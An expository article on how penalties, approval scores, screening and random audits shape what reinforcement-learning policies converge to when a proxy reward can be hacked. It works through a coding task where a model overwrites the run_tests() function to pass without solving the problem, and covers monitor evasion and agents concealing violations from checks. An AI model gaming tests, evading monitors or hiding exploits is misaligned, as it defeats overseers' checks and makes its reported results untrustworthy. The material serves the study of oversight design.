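# Oversight terms against reward hacking: how penalties and approval change what a trained policy converges to

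## What an oversight term is and how it enters training

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, a scoring rule turns the result into a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Training changes the policy, which is the rule that maps a situation to an action. Today the policy is usually a neural network. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a thermostat that can switch a heater on or off and earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. It begins by switching at random and, over many episodes, settles on something like "on below 70, off otherwise". For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is a complete answer, which usually receives a single score.

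Designers can rarely score exactly what they want, the true reward, so they train on a proxy reward that measures it imperfectly. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) illustrates this gap with a robot in a five-by-five grid that has four dirty cells and a bin. The robot can carry dirt to the bin or cover the dirt with a rug. The proxy reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts the cells that do not look dirty, while the true reward counts deliveries to the bin. Osei wrote two policies by hand and ran them on 20 random layouts. Their sensor scores were nearly equal, at 24.0 for the policy that covered dirt and 23.9 for the policy that used the bin, but the first delivered nothing and the second delivered 3.6 loads on average.

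An exploit is a way to earn proxy reward without doing the intended task, and reward hacking is behaviour that uses an exploit. One remedy is to have an overseer judge what the policy does and to include that judgement in the reward. An oversight term is any part of the reward based on such a judgement, such as a deduction for a suspicious answer or a score for an approved one. The overseer can be a person, but in most experiments from 2025 and 2026 it is a monitor, an automated detector that flags suspected exploits. Findings about monitors may not apply to people.

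### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Take an environment, a set of policies and two reward functions, and write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the total reward that policy π can expect under each. The pair of reward functions is hackable if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that

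J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward and a true reward form a hackable pair if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. If no two policies allow this, the pair is unhackable, and increasing the proxy reward never lowers the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with a true reward of 1 per room. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms (1 to 0) but lower on the true reward (1 to 2), so the proxy and true reward are a hackable pair. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists among the robot's eight possible cleaning plans.

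That safety disappears once the robot may act at random. A policy that always cleans the attic and nothing else earns 1 on both scores. A policy that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic half the time, earns 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true reward, so the two scores rank these policies in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues proved a general result for the set of all stochastic policies, meaning policies that may choose actions with any probabilities. Over that set, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if one of them is trivial (every policy earns the same) or the two are equivalent (they rank all policies in the same order). Their abstract mentions only the trivial case, but the theorem allows both.

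The reason is that a policy's expected reward is a sum over every situation and action of the reward there, multiplied by how often the policy ends up there. For each reward function, this sum increases fastest in a fixed direction as those frequencies change. Unless two reward functions share exactly the same direction, some small shift in the frequencies raises one expected reward and lowers the other, and a policy that can adjust its probabilities freely can make that shift. Looking only at policies that already score close to the best on the proxy does not help, because small shifts are still available among them. For a finite list of policies, however, non-trivial and non-equivalent unhackable pairs of reward functions always exist, given a minor extra condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) supplied as a correction. A language model is closer to a policy with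 freely adjustable probabilities, since training adjusts the probabilities of its answers continuously.

The theorem is about hackability, which Skalse and colleagues say is far from a guarantee of hacking. Under the definition, a policy with a terrible proxy score and an excellent true score is enough to make a pair hackable, even if training would never find that policy. They remark that an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change along the way. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the related point that a trained policy may do well or badly even when the pair is hackable. A later definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, restated in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), is closer to what practitioners worry about. Under this definition, the proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of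 some reference policy, and hacking occurs only when optimising the proxy yields a lower true reward than the reference policy had.

A proxy reward plus an oversight term is another reward function, so the theorem applies to the sum. The sum is still hackable unless it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or scores all policies equally. The term may also bring exploits of its own. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that each added reward component gives the policy something new to exploit. A more useful test than strict safety is therefore whether training is likely to reach better policies with the term than without it.

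### A coding task with a loophole

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) give a concrete example of this test. They train Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on medium and hard programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. One problem gives two sorted lists of numbers and asks for the median of all the numbers combined. An answer earns 0.5 if its code compiles and 3.0 more if it passes every test, so a correct solution earns 3.5. In the standard version, passing only some of the tests earns nothing extra.

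The loophole is that an answer can replace the function that tests it. According to the prompt, a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution. If the answer defines its own run_tests(), that definition overrides the real one and the real tests never run. Even a run_tests() that does nothing is enough for wrong code to earn the same 3.5 as correct code.

The true reward here is whether the code passes the real tests. Wong and colleagues can run those separately, so they know which answers are exploits, which designers of ordinary training runs often cannot know. They count an answer as reward hacking only if it passes its own replacement tests and fails the real ones. An answer that overwrites run_tests() and also solves the problem goes into a separate category. When they evaluate a trained model, they rename the function so that a fixed habit of writing run_tests() no longer works.

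The exploit and a correct solution both earn a reward of 3.5, but the exploit earns it more reliably. Before training, the model's success rate on these problems is about 20%, while overwriting the tests works however hard the problem is.

### From scores to changes in the policy

It is tempting to say that training finds the policy with the highest reward. That policy is the goal on paper: designers write down an objective, the average reward the policy earns, and the best policy is the one that maximises it. The algorithm never computes that policy. It samples some answers from the current policy, scores them, and changes the network's parameters slightly. In its basic form the change is

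new parameters = old parameters + step size × average of (advantage × direction that makes the answer more likely).

The advantage measures how much better an answer scored than the answers it is compared with. Lambert explains that a positive advantage makes the answer more probable, a negative one makes it less probable, and an advantage of zero has no effect.

The best policy under a reward with an oversight term shows which way training pushes, but a particular run may end somewhere else. An exploit that the policy never samples receives no reinforcement, however high its reward would be, so training can settle on a policy well short of the best. The update makes behaviour that scored well more common, which doesn't require the network to represent reward or seek it. Many set-ups also subtract a small penalty for drifting from the starting model, which further limits how far the policy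 moves. Wong and colleagues give this penalty a weight of 0.001.

Their training method is GRPO, or group relative policy optimization. At each step it takes 16 prompts and samples 16 answers to each one. Within each group of 16, the advantage of an answer is

(its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation.

Every token of the answer, that is, every word or piece of a word, gets the same advantage.

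Suppose that in one group 12 answers compile but fail, two solve the problem honestly and two overwrite the tests, and that the overseer catches both exploits and flags nothing else. The table shows the advantages with no oversight, with a penalty of 3.0 on each exploit, and with both exploits dropped from the calculation. The group is invented, but the rewards are those of the coding task.

| Answers in the group | No oversight | Penalty of 3.0 | Exploits dropped |
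|---|---|---|---|
| 12 failed attempts | −0.58 | −0.38 | −0.41 |
| 2 honest solutions | +1.73 | +2.65 | +2.45 |
| 2 exploits | +1.73 | −0.38 | 0 |

Without oversight, training reinforces exploits just as strongly as honest solutions. The penalty gives an exploit the same reward as a failed attempt. Because fewer attempts in the group then count as successes, training also reinforces the honest solutions more strongly. Dropping the exploits from training has a similar effect on the honest solutions, but it neither reinforces nor discourages the exploits directly.

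A penalty can also have no effect, because only score differences within a group count. If all 16 answers are exploits and the overseer flags every one, all 16 scores fall by the same amount, every advantage is zero, and the reward gives the policy no push away from exploiting. According to Lambert, dividing by the standard deviation also creates a bias towards prompts where nearly all answers score alike. In the coding task, a single unflagged exploit alongside 15 failed attempts would get an advantage of +3.87, more than twice the figure in the table. GRPO therefore strongly reinforces the first successful exploit on a hard problem. Some variants leave out the division for this reason.

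### The forms an overseer's judgement can take

A penalty lowers the proxy reward when the overseer objects. Wong and colleagues compare a thresholded penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount once the monitor's score passes a cut-off, with a graded one that grows with the score. Osei deducted 2 points each time the cleaning robot covered dirt and 2 more if it was still carrying dirt when time ran out. After training on a single layout, the robot covered no dirt and delivered two of the four loads. The reported totals also include one load that the robot picked up but never delivered, which is one of the two behaviours the penalty was meant to stop, although Osei describes the gaming as eliminated.

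With an approval score, the overseer rates each action or answer, and training either adds this rating to the proxy reward or uses it instead. If the overseer fails to recognise an exploit, a penalty leaves the exploit's full proxy reward in place, while an approval score that replaces the proxy rewards the exploit according to how good the overseer believes it is.

A hard constraint limits flagged behaviour instead of penalizing it, for example by ending the episode or blocking the action once the limit is reached. In Osei's cleaning world, the total proxy reward gained in an episode always equals the true reward plus the number of penalized events, so capping those events at K guarantees a true reward of at least the proxy reward minus K in every episode, not just on average. Osei derived this guarantee but did not train the capped version. The guarantee also requires the penalized events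 to include every way to fool the sensor, which can be arranged in a world of 25 cells but is much harder elsewhere. *IR³* (2026) describes a compromise for language models, in which the penalty's weight rises automatically while average hacking is above a ceiling and decreases once hacking falls below it.

Screening leaves the reward unchanged and removes flagged answers from training, as in the last column of the table. It is a filter on the data rather than a term in the reward, but it uses the same judgement from the same overseer. With screening, the policy learns from fewer answers at each step, and when the monitor flags most of a group, there may be few left to compare.

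### Where people enter

People can rate the outputs themselves. Lambert traces this practice to TAMER, a system in which humans scored an agent's actions one after another, and to 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues, who asked people to choose between pairs of clips of an agent playing Atari games. But training soon produces too many outputs to rate by hand. One run of the coding task produces 256 answers a step for 400 steps, or 102,400 answers. The usual solution is a reward model, a network that learns to predict human ratings and then scores the outputs. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, people compared answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the resulting reward model scored the answers to another 31,000 or so during reinforcement learning. The policy is then trained on the reward model's predictions, which contain errors, rather than directly on human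 ratings.

Human judgement can also enter through the labelled data used to train a monitor. Wong and colleagues use several monitors, including a probe, which is a small classifier that takes the policy's internal activations as input. They trained it on examples from other settings, labelled for deceptive intent. They trained a second probe on answers from earlier runs of the coding task, using the real tests to label them, so no person judged the individual answers.

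When a model does the judging, people contribute mostly a page of instructions. Wong and colleagues have a larger language model, Qwen3 235B, rate each answer from 0 to 10 for reward hacking. Their instructions describe reward hacking in general terms and explain how the evaluation works without revealing the loophole. The instructions also tell the judge to go by what a response does, not what its comments claim. Because the judge applies the same instructions to every answer, it is likely to keep missing anything they leave out.

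People may also check the automated judgements. In a companion task on medical advice, a judge model decides whether an answer agrees with a physician's. Human reviewers who could not see the judge's labels agreed with 96% of them in a sample of 50. In a biography-writing task, reviewers agreed with 88.5% of the labels on whether a factual claim had support. These checks covered the models that compute the reward in these tasks, not the monitors used to look for hacking. They also measure accuracy only on the sampled answers, and training can shift the policy towards different kinds of answers.

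## Working out whether a penalty changes the best policy

A penalty changes the best policy only if it leaves some other behaviour with a higher expected reward than the exploit. When the policy has just two options, as in the coding task, a few lines of algebra give the size of penalty needed.

### The break-even penalty

Write a for the reward of an answer that passes the tests and b for the reward of one that fails. An honest attempt passes with probability s, the solve rate, and the exploit always passes. The overseer subtracts a penalty P from every answer it flags. It flags exploits with probability d, the detection rate, and honest attempts with probability f, the false-positive rate. The expected rewards are

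exploiting: a − dP

honest work: b + s(a − b) − fP.

Honest work earns more when (d − f)P > (1 − s)(a − b). If d is larger than f, this means

P > (1 − s)(a − b) ÷ (d − f).

The right-hand side is the break-even penalty. Its numerator is the exploit's average reward advantage without oversight, which is the difference in reward between passing and failing multiplied by how often honest work fails. Its denominator is the rate at which the overseer flags exploits minus the rate at which it flags honest attempts.

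Wong and colleagues simulated a monitor with 90% accuracy by flipping a random tenth of the true labels, so d = 0.9 and f = 0.1. They put the solve rate at about 35% by the time hacking breaks out and set the penalty at 3.0. Exploiting then earns 3.5 − 2.7 = 0.8 and honest work earns 0.5 + 1.05 − 0.3 = 1.25, as they report. The break-even penalty is 0.65 × 3.0 ÷ 0.8, or about 2.44, so a penalty of 3.0 is enough to make honest work earn more. The break-even penalty and the numbers derived from it below are new calculations, not results from their paper.

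The penalty is only just large enough. At a solve rate of 20%, where the model starts, the break-even penalty rises to 3.0, and cheating and honest attempts have the same expected reward. For a problem that the policy never solves, the break-even penalty is 3.75. A policy that always wrote correct code would gain nothing by cheating, so any penalty would make cheating the worse option.

A policy can also behave differently on different problems, so honest work and exploiting should be compared using the solve rate for each problem. With a penalty of 3.0, the best policy works honestly on problems it can solve more than 20% of the time and exploits the rest, even though honest work earns more reward on average. GRPO also makes this comparison separately for each problem.

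If d equals f, the penalty lowers both expected rewards by the same amount, and the exploit keeps its lead of 1.95 however large the penalty is. The least accurate monitor that Wong and colleagues simulated, which was right half the time, had d equal to f. If d is smaller than f, raising the penalty widens the exploit's lead.

The difference d − f also appears in work on noisy rewards. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied training in which an unreliable checker supplies the whole reward, 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. Under GRPO, they derived that the share p of bad answers changes at the rate

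−η × (J ÷ σ) × p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the step size, σ is the standard deviation of the reward, and J is how much more often the checker accepts good answers than bad ones. If a monitor acts as the checker, accepting whatever it does not flag, J equals d − f. Bad answers die out when J is positive and take over when it is negative. At zero, nothing changes. When Rad and colleagues trained a small language model on Python problems with artificial noise, accuracy switched from rising to falling where J crossed zero. Above zero, their analysis implies that noise mainly slows learning down.

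A penalty added to a proxy reward has to offset the higher reward the exploit earns before the penalty is applied. With a penalty of 3.0 and a solve rate of 35%, d − f has to exceed 0.65, not just zero.

### When the policy can also refuse

Raising the penalty as far as possible is not a solution, because false positives make honest work less attractive too. Suppose the policy can refuse to answer, which earns 0 and never triggers the monitor. Honest work beats refusing only while

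P < (b + s(a − b)) ÷ f.

With the 90% monitor, that limit is 1.55 ÷ 0.1 = 15.5, so honest work is the best option for any penalty between 2.44 and 15.5. With a 70% monitor (d = 0.7, f = 0.3), the range shrinks to between 4.88 and 5.17, and the best option is the exploit just below that range and refusing just above it. Such a range exists only if d ÷ f is greater than the exploit's unpenalised reward divided by that of honest work, which is 3.5 ÷ 1.55, or about 2.26. The 70% monitor just meets this condition, with a ratio of 2.33.

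In the coding task, code that compiles without attempting the problem earns 0.5, which is more than refusing earns. Wong and colleagues found that some policies learned to do this. In 12 of their 670 training runs, usually with a monitor, answers degenerated into trivial programs, blank space or garbled text. One such program just returned its input. This began in groups where the monitor had flagged most of the answers, often wrongly. A useless answer that the monitor didn't flag then had the highest reward in its group, so training reinforced it.

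If the alternative is a trivial answer worth 0.5, the upper limit on the penalty drops to s(a − b) ÷ f. That is 10.5 for the 90% monitor and 3.5 for the 70% monitor. The second limit is below that monitor's break-even penalty of 4.88, so no penalty makes honest work the best option with the 70% monitor. A workable range of penalties exists only if the solve rate times the detection rate exceeds the false-positive rate.

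The table applies the formulas to the simulated 90% monitor and to real monitors that Wong and colleagues tested on held-out answers. The probe is the one they trained on examples of deception, shown at three cut-offs for flagging an answer. The last column gives the penalty above which a trivial answer beats honest work.

| Monitor | d | f | Break-even, s = 0.35 | Break-even, s = 0.20 | Upper limit, s = 0.35 |
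|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.44 | 3.00 | 10.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 judge | 0.871 | 0.047 | 2.37 | 2.91 | 22.3 |
| Qwen3 235B judge | 0.673 | 0.035 | 3.06 | 3.76 | 30.0 |
| Probe, standard cut-off | 0.51 | 0.096 | 4.71 | 5.80 | 10.9 |
| Probe, strict cut-off | 0.13 | 0.008 | 16.0 | 19.7 | 131 |
| Probe, loose cut-off | 0.88 | 0.397 | 4.04 | 4.97 | 2.6 |

Wong and colleagues first used the Qwen3 235B judge and the standard probe with a penalty of 3.0, and most of those runs ended in reward hacking. They attribute this to policies learning to evade the monitors, which they document in detail. But the table suggests that the penalty was too small, clearly for the probe and marginally for the judge. Even without evasion, exploiting would have earned the policy more reward than not exploiting.

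The loose cut-off catches far more exploits, which lowers the break-even penalty, but it also flags so many honest answers that no penalty works. Even so, in one run with this probe the policy never adopted the exploit. Training does not always reach the best policy. One possible reason is the factor p² in the equation from Rad and colleagues, which makes rare behaviour spread very slowly.

An exploit can be the best available strategy even when it earns less reward than success. In the medical task, half of the training questions suggest a wrong diagnosis. A correct answer earns 1.0, and an incorrect answer that agrees with the patient earns 0.5. This sycophancy is a suboptimal strategy, as Wong and colleagues call it, only for a policy that can answer correctly more than half the time. On their standard training questions, the model starts at about 25% accuracy, so agreeing earns roughly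 0.25 more on average. Their baseline probe had d = 0.18 and f = 0.104, which puts the break-even penalty near 3.3. They used a penalty of 1.0, and hacking did not decrease.

All of these figures treat d, f and s as constants. In training, the solve rate usually rises, which lowers the break-even penalty, while evasion reduces the detection rate, which raises the break-even penalty. Checking a random fraction of answers shrinks d and f by the same factor, so the penalty has to grow by that factor. If the overseer can't detect an exploit, d is zero and no penalty is large enough.

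### A sudden switch or a gradual one

In the two-option case, the best policy changes abruptly. Below a penalty of 2.44 it always exploits, and above 2.44 it never does.

The change becomes gradual if training also penalises distance from the starting policy. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which grows as the new policy's probabilities move away from the old ones. Let E be the expected reward for exploiting and H the expected reward for honest work, both including the oversight penalty. If q is the share of exploits in the new policy and q₀ the share in the starting policy, training maximises

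qE + (1 − q)H − β[q ln(q/q₀) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))],

where β sets how much distance costs. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to q is zero:

E − H = β[ln(q/(1 − q)) − ln(q₀/(1 − q₀))].

Since q/(1 − q) is the odds of exploiting, this is the same as

new odds = old odds × exp((E − H)/β).

Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, proves that, for any number of possible answers, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β) and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Researchers in control theory, reinforcement learning and language-model training each derived this formula separately.

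The next table shows the share of exploits under the best policy for the 90% monitor and a 35% solve rate. The value β = 0.5 and the starting shares are illustrative.

| Penalty | No cost for distance | β = 0.5, starting at 50% | β = 0.5, starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 98% | 33% |
| 1 | 100% | 91% | 9% |
| 2 | 100% | 67% | 2% |
| 2.44 | tie | 50% | 1% |
| 3 | 0% | 29% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 0.08% |

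At break-even, the policy exploits as often as it did at the start. A smaller penalty still helps. If a policy exploits 1% of the time at the start, a penalty of 2 holds that share to 2%, compared with 33% without a penalty. A larger penalty reduces the share further, but never to zero.

β determines how gradual the change is. With Wong and colleagues' value of 0.001, a reward difference of 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 22,000. This comparison is rough because GRPO rescales rewards within each group, but with such a small β the change is nearly abrupt. The table also treats honest work as a single option with a fixed solve rate. In the general formula, probability also moves from failing code to correct code, so the solve rate would rise.

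### Added rewards that cannot change the best policy

Some added rewards do not change the best policy, however large they are. They come from research on reward shaping, the practice of adding hints to the reward so that an agent learns faster.

Rewarding progress towards a goal can change the best policy to one that never reaches it. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) give the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and earns 100 for reaching a goal. If the designers add 3 points for every move towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so each round trip gains 1 point. With no time limit, going back and forth earns more than reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm had a similar result in 1998 when they rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards its goal without punishing it for driving away. It rode in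 circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point.

The remedy in Klassen's example is to subtract 3 points for every step back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general rule. Assign each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential. For a move from s to the next situation s′, add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, the weight on rewards one step later. Added rewards of this form never change which policies are best.

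The proof is short. Over two moves, from s₀ to s₁ to s₂, the added rewards total

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀).

The potential of the middle situation cancels. On a path of any length, only the potentials at the two ends remain, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows. The policy has no control over where it starts, so the first term is the same for every policy. In a task that goes on forever, discounting shrinks the last term to zero, provided the potential stays within fixed bounds. In a task that ends, the last term is zero if every final situation has a potential of zero, a requirement that *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states. Every policy's total then changes by the same amount. Single steps around a loop can still earn a positive bonus, but *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement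 Learning* (2026) points out that no policy can raise its total by going around the loop.

This is useful for speeding up learning, but it would make an oversight term pointless. Suppose Osei had based the cleaning robot's 2-point deduction for covering dirt on a potential of −2 for each covered cell, with a potential of zero at the end and no discounting. The robot would lose 2 points when it covered the dirt and get them back when the episode ended, so covering dirt would earn the same total reward as it would without the deduction. In the coding task, each episode is a single answer, so a term of this kind reduces to −Φ(prompt). This is the same for every answer to the prompt, so GRPO removes it when it subtracts the group's mean.

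A penalty for distance from the starting policy does not change this. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that in the closely related case of entropy regularisation, which rewards a policy for staying random, potential-based terms shift the value of every action in a situation equally. They therefore cannot produce even the gradual change in the table above. Adding such a term also leaves the proxy reward's ranking of all policies unchanged, so the proxy remains just as hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense.

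An oversight term therefore has to include something that later rewards do not cancel, but that alone isn't enough to change the best policy. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, only potential-based terms are guaranteed to preserve the best policy. Any other term changes the best policy in some task, though not necessarily in the one at hand. For example, a penalty of 2 in the coding task is not potential-based, but it is below break-even, so exploiting remains the best policy.

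### When effort is divided between several qualities

In the coding task, the policy chooses between an exploit and an honest attempt. Other reward hacking is a matter of degree, such as when answers become longer and more flattering but less accurate. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) models this by adapting economics work by Holmström and Milgrom (1991), who showed that people with several tasks shift their effort towards the ones that are easy to measure.

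Their main result starts from four assumptions. Output has at least two qualities, the evaluation captures fewer of them than there are, the agent responds to the evaluation, and the agent has a limited budget of effort. The proof needs some further modelling choices. The designers value a weighted sum of the qualities, with a true weight wᵢ on quality i, and effort spent on a quality has diminishing returns. The agent divides its effort as if it were maximising a similar sum with these effective weights:

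scored quality: λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ

unscored quality: (1 − λ)wᵢ.

Here rᵢ is the weight of quality i in the evaluation. The alignment gap λ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the agent's behaviour follows the evaluation instead of the designers' goal. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing how the agent behaves with and without evaluation.

The main proposition is that unscored qualities never get more effort than they would under the designers' ideal division, and normally get less. The actual division differs from the ideal one, and the result is worth less to the designers.

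A policy has one unit of effort to divide between two qualities, each equal to the square root of the effort spent on it and each with a true weight of 1. The evaluation scores only the first, with a weight of 1, and the alignment gap is one half, so the effective weights are 1 and 0.5. The best split under these weights equalises the marginal return on effort, which for square roots makes effort proportional to the square of the weight. The ratio is 1 to 0.25, so effort splits 80/20 instead of the ideal 50/50. Despite this large shift in effort, the designers lose only about 5%, getting √0.8 + √0.2 = 1.342 instead of 1.414.

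Now let an overseer score the second quality as well:

| Evaluation weight on second quality | Split of effort | Value to the designers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80/20 | 1.342 |
| 0.5 | 64/36 | 1.400 |
| 1 | 50/50 | 1.414 |
| 3 | 20/80 | 1.342 |

This case has no break-even point, because each increase in the overseer's weight shifts some effort. Setting the weight too high does as much harm as setting it to zero.

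If there are three equal qualities and the evaluation scores only the first, effort splits roughly 67/17/17. Scoring the second as well changes the split to 44/44/11. The designers are better off overall, but the quality still unscored gets a third less effort than before. This resembles the "whack-a-mole" pattern that Wang and Huang describe, in which each fix leads to gaming somewhere else.

Wang and Huang define a distortion index, the effective weight divided by the true weight, to predict which qualities will get too little effort. Designers can often calculate it before deployment, since they can measure how strongly a reward model responds to each quality. According to Wang and Huang, if all qualities have the same returns to effort, a scored quality gets too much effort exactly when its index is above 1. The 80/20 example contradicts this, because the first quality has an index of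 exactly 1 but gets 80% of the effort instead of 50%. If its evaluation weight falls to 0.8, its index is 0.9, which should mean too little effort, but it still gets 76%. Because the qualities compete for one budget, whether one gets too much effort depends on how its index compares with the others. In the 80/20 example the dividing line is about 0.79, the square root of the average squared index. The index is therefore more useful for ranking qualities by how far their effort departs from the ideal than for identifying which of them get too much.

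### How much of this is inevitable

Wang and Huang's four assumptions do not by themselves establish their claim that reward hacking is "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". Suppose an evaluator reports only the sum of the two qualities. It meets the assumption of finite evaluation because it compresses two qualities into one score, but an agent that maximises this score divides its effort 50/50, as the designers want.

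They answer the objection that one overall score could cover everything by saying that a single score lets the agent improve in only one direction. That is true, but nothing is lost if that direction matches the true goal. The distortion in their model comes from the condition that the evaluation gives some qualities no weight, which is stronger than assuming only that evaluation is limited. Skalse and colleagues' theorem is a better guide here because it depends on whether the score ranks policies as the true reward does. In practice nobody knows the right weights exactly, so some distortion is very likely, and its size depends on how wrong the weights are.

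The proposition also requires that the first bit of effort on any quality be extremely valuable, a condition Wang and Huang treat as optional. Suppose instead that returns follow ln(1 + effort), the true weights are 10 and 1, and there is one unit of effort to spend. The ideal is then to put all of it into the first quality. An agent whose evaluation scores only that quality does the same, so there is no distortion and no loss.

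A second proposition concerns agents that use tools. Wang and Huang assume that each tool adds a quality the agent must get right, and that many pairs of tools add another. If every pair does, 10 tools bring at least 55 qualities and 20 tools at least 210. An evaluation with one check per tool would cover 18% of the qualities with 10 tools and under 10% with 20. They conclude that hacking becomes more severe without limit as the number of tools grows.

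The fall in coverage follows from the assumptions, but the growing severity does not. If we extend the square-root example to many equally important qualities, keeping the same alignment gap and an evaluation weight of 1 on each scored quality, the designers lose about 5% of the achievable value with 10 tools, 3.4% with 20 and less than 1% with 100. Because so few qualities are scored and each has diminishing returns, most of the effort stays where the designers want it. The loss would be larger if the evaluation weighted its few checks more heavily or if the unscored qualities mattered more. To estimate the damage, we need to know how much each missed quality matters and how strongly the reward pulls effort away from it, as well as how many qualities the overseer misses.

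## Checking only some outputs, and what a caught exploit should earn

A reliable check, such as running the real tests or having an expert read the code, often takes too much time or money to use on every output. If designers check only a sample, they will miss many exploits, but a larger penalty on the ones they catch can make up for this.

### Fewer checks, larger penalties

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, worked out this trade-off for law enforcement. In Becker's model, a person commits an offence if its expected utility is higher than that of the best alternative. For an offence that brings in Y, with a probability p of conviction and a fine F, the expected utility is

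pU(Y − F) + (1 − p)U(Y),

where U converts income into utility. If offenders are neutral towards risk, only the product pF affects their decision. A certain fine of $100 and a 1% chance of a $10,000 fine deter them equally well. Cutting p and raising F in proportion therefore leaves the number of offences unchanged and saves the cost of catching offenders, so the cheapest policy is to bring p close to zero and make F very large.

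The argument is even stronger for people who dislike risk. It fails for people who seek risk, because they respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment. Becker took statistics on serious crime in the United States as a sign that offenders there were risk-seeking. Reinforcement learning maximises average reward, so the risk-neutral case applies here.

In the coding task, passing earns 3.5 and failing earns 0.5, so honest work earns 1.55 on average at a solve rate of 35%. Suppose a perfectly reliable check covers a random share p of the answers that pass, and a caught exploit earns c instead of 3.5. Failed answers need no check, since the exploit always passes. Honest work then earns more than exploiting when

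3.5 − p(3.5 − c) < 1.55, or p > 1.95 ÷ (3.5 − c).

This is the break-even formula with a detection rate of p, no false positives and a penalty of 3.5 − c. The table gives the share of passing answers that designers must check.

| A caught exploit earns | s = 0.35 | s = 0.20 | s = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (same as failing) | 65% | 80% | 100% |
| 0 | 56% | 69% | 86% |
| −2.5 | 32.5% | 40% | 50% |
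| −11.5 | 13% | 16% | 20% |

In theory, designers can check as small a share of passing answers as they like if the penalty for a caught exploit is large enough. At a solve rate of 35%, checking 1% would work if a caught exploit earned less than −191.5.

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, prove a similar result for a large population of people who claim benefits or credit and may lie about their circumstances. An auditor announces how often it will audit each kind of claim, and the claimants settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the auditor. Even then, a larger penalty never leaves the auditor worse off, because the auditor can cut the audit probability in proportion. This keeps every claimant's expected penalty and every equilibrium the same while reducing the number of audits.

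In their two-type example, a low claim earns 1, a high claim earns 2, and the penalty for a false high claim is 4. Low types report truthfully once the auditor checks more than a quarter of high claims. Doubling the penalty would lower this threshold to an eighth. They also show that a fixed audit budget can fail. If the auditor can check at most a quarter of the whole population, then under any audit rule there is an equilibrium in which everyone makes the high claim, because with so many high claims the chance of a check is too low to deter false ones.

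### When the agent can hide what it did

Das and colleagues assume that an audit always exposes a false claim. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, drop this assumption. In their model, an agent chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action, and also decides how much to hide the unauthorised one, for example by altering records. Rare random checks deter every type of agent if three conditions hold:

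- The evidence of a violation survives attempts to hide it.
- The agent cannot find out before acting whether it will face a check.
- The designers can make the penalty as large as they need, instead of only withholding the reward for the task.

The last condition is hard to meet with people, who have limited wealth and may refuse a job that exposes them to huge fines. The designers of an AI system write its training objective, so they can choose any penalty, but this freedom does not improve the evidence.

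The coding task illustrates why. Suppose hiding an exploit lowers the policy's reward by 0.5 and reduces the chance that a check exposes it from 100% to 10%. A caught exploit earns −2.5, which is 6 less than an undetected one. This table gives gains relative to honest work at a solve rate of 35%, and the last column assumes the policy chooses whichever kind of exploit earns more.

| Share of passing answers checked | Gain from an open exploit | Gain from a hidden exploit | Share of exploits caught |
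|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.65 | 1.42 | 5% |
| 30% | 0.15 | 1.27 | 3% |
| 100% | −4.05 | 0.85 | 10% |

When the share of outputs checked rises from 5% to 30%, hiding becomes worthwhile and the overseer catches a smaller share of exploits than before. Gans and Holden prove that, in general, stronger checking deters some violations, but agents that still violate hide more, so the catch rate among them can fall. The harm these agents do to third parties can also rise. A low catch rate is therefore poor evidence that exploits are rare.

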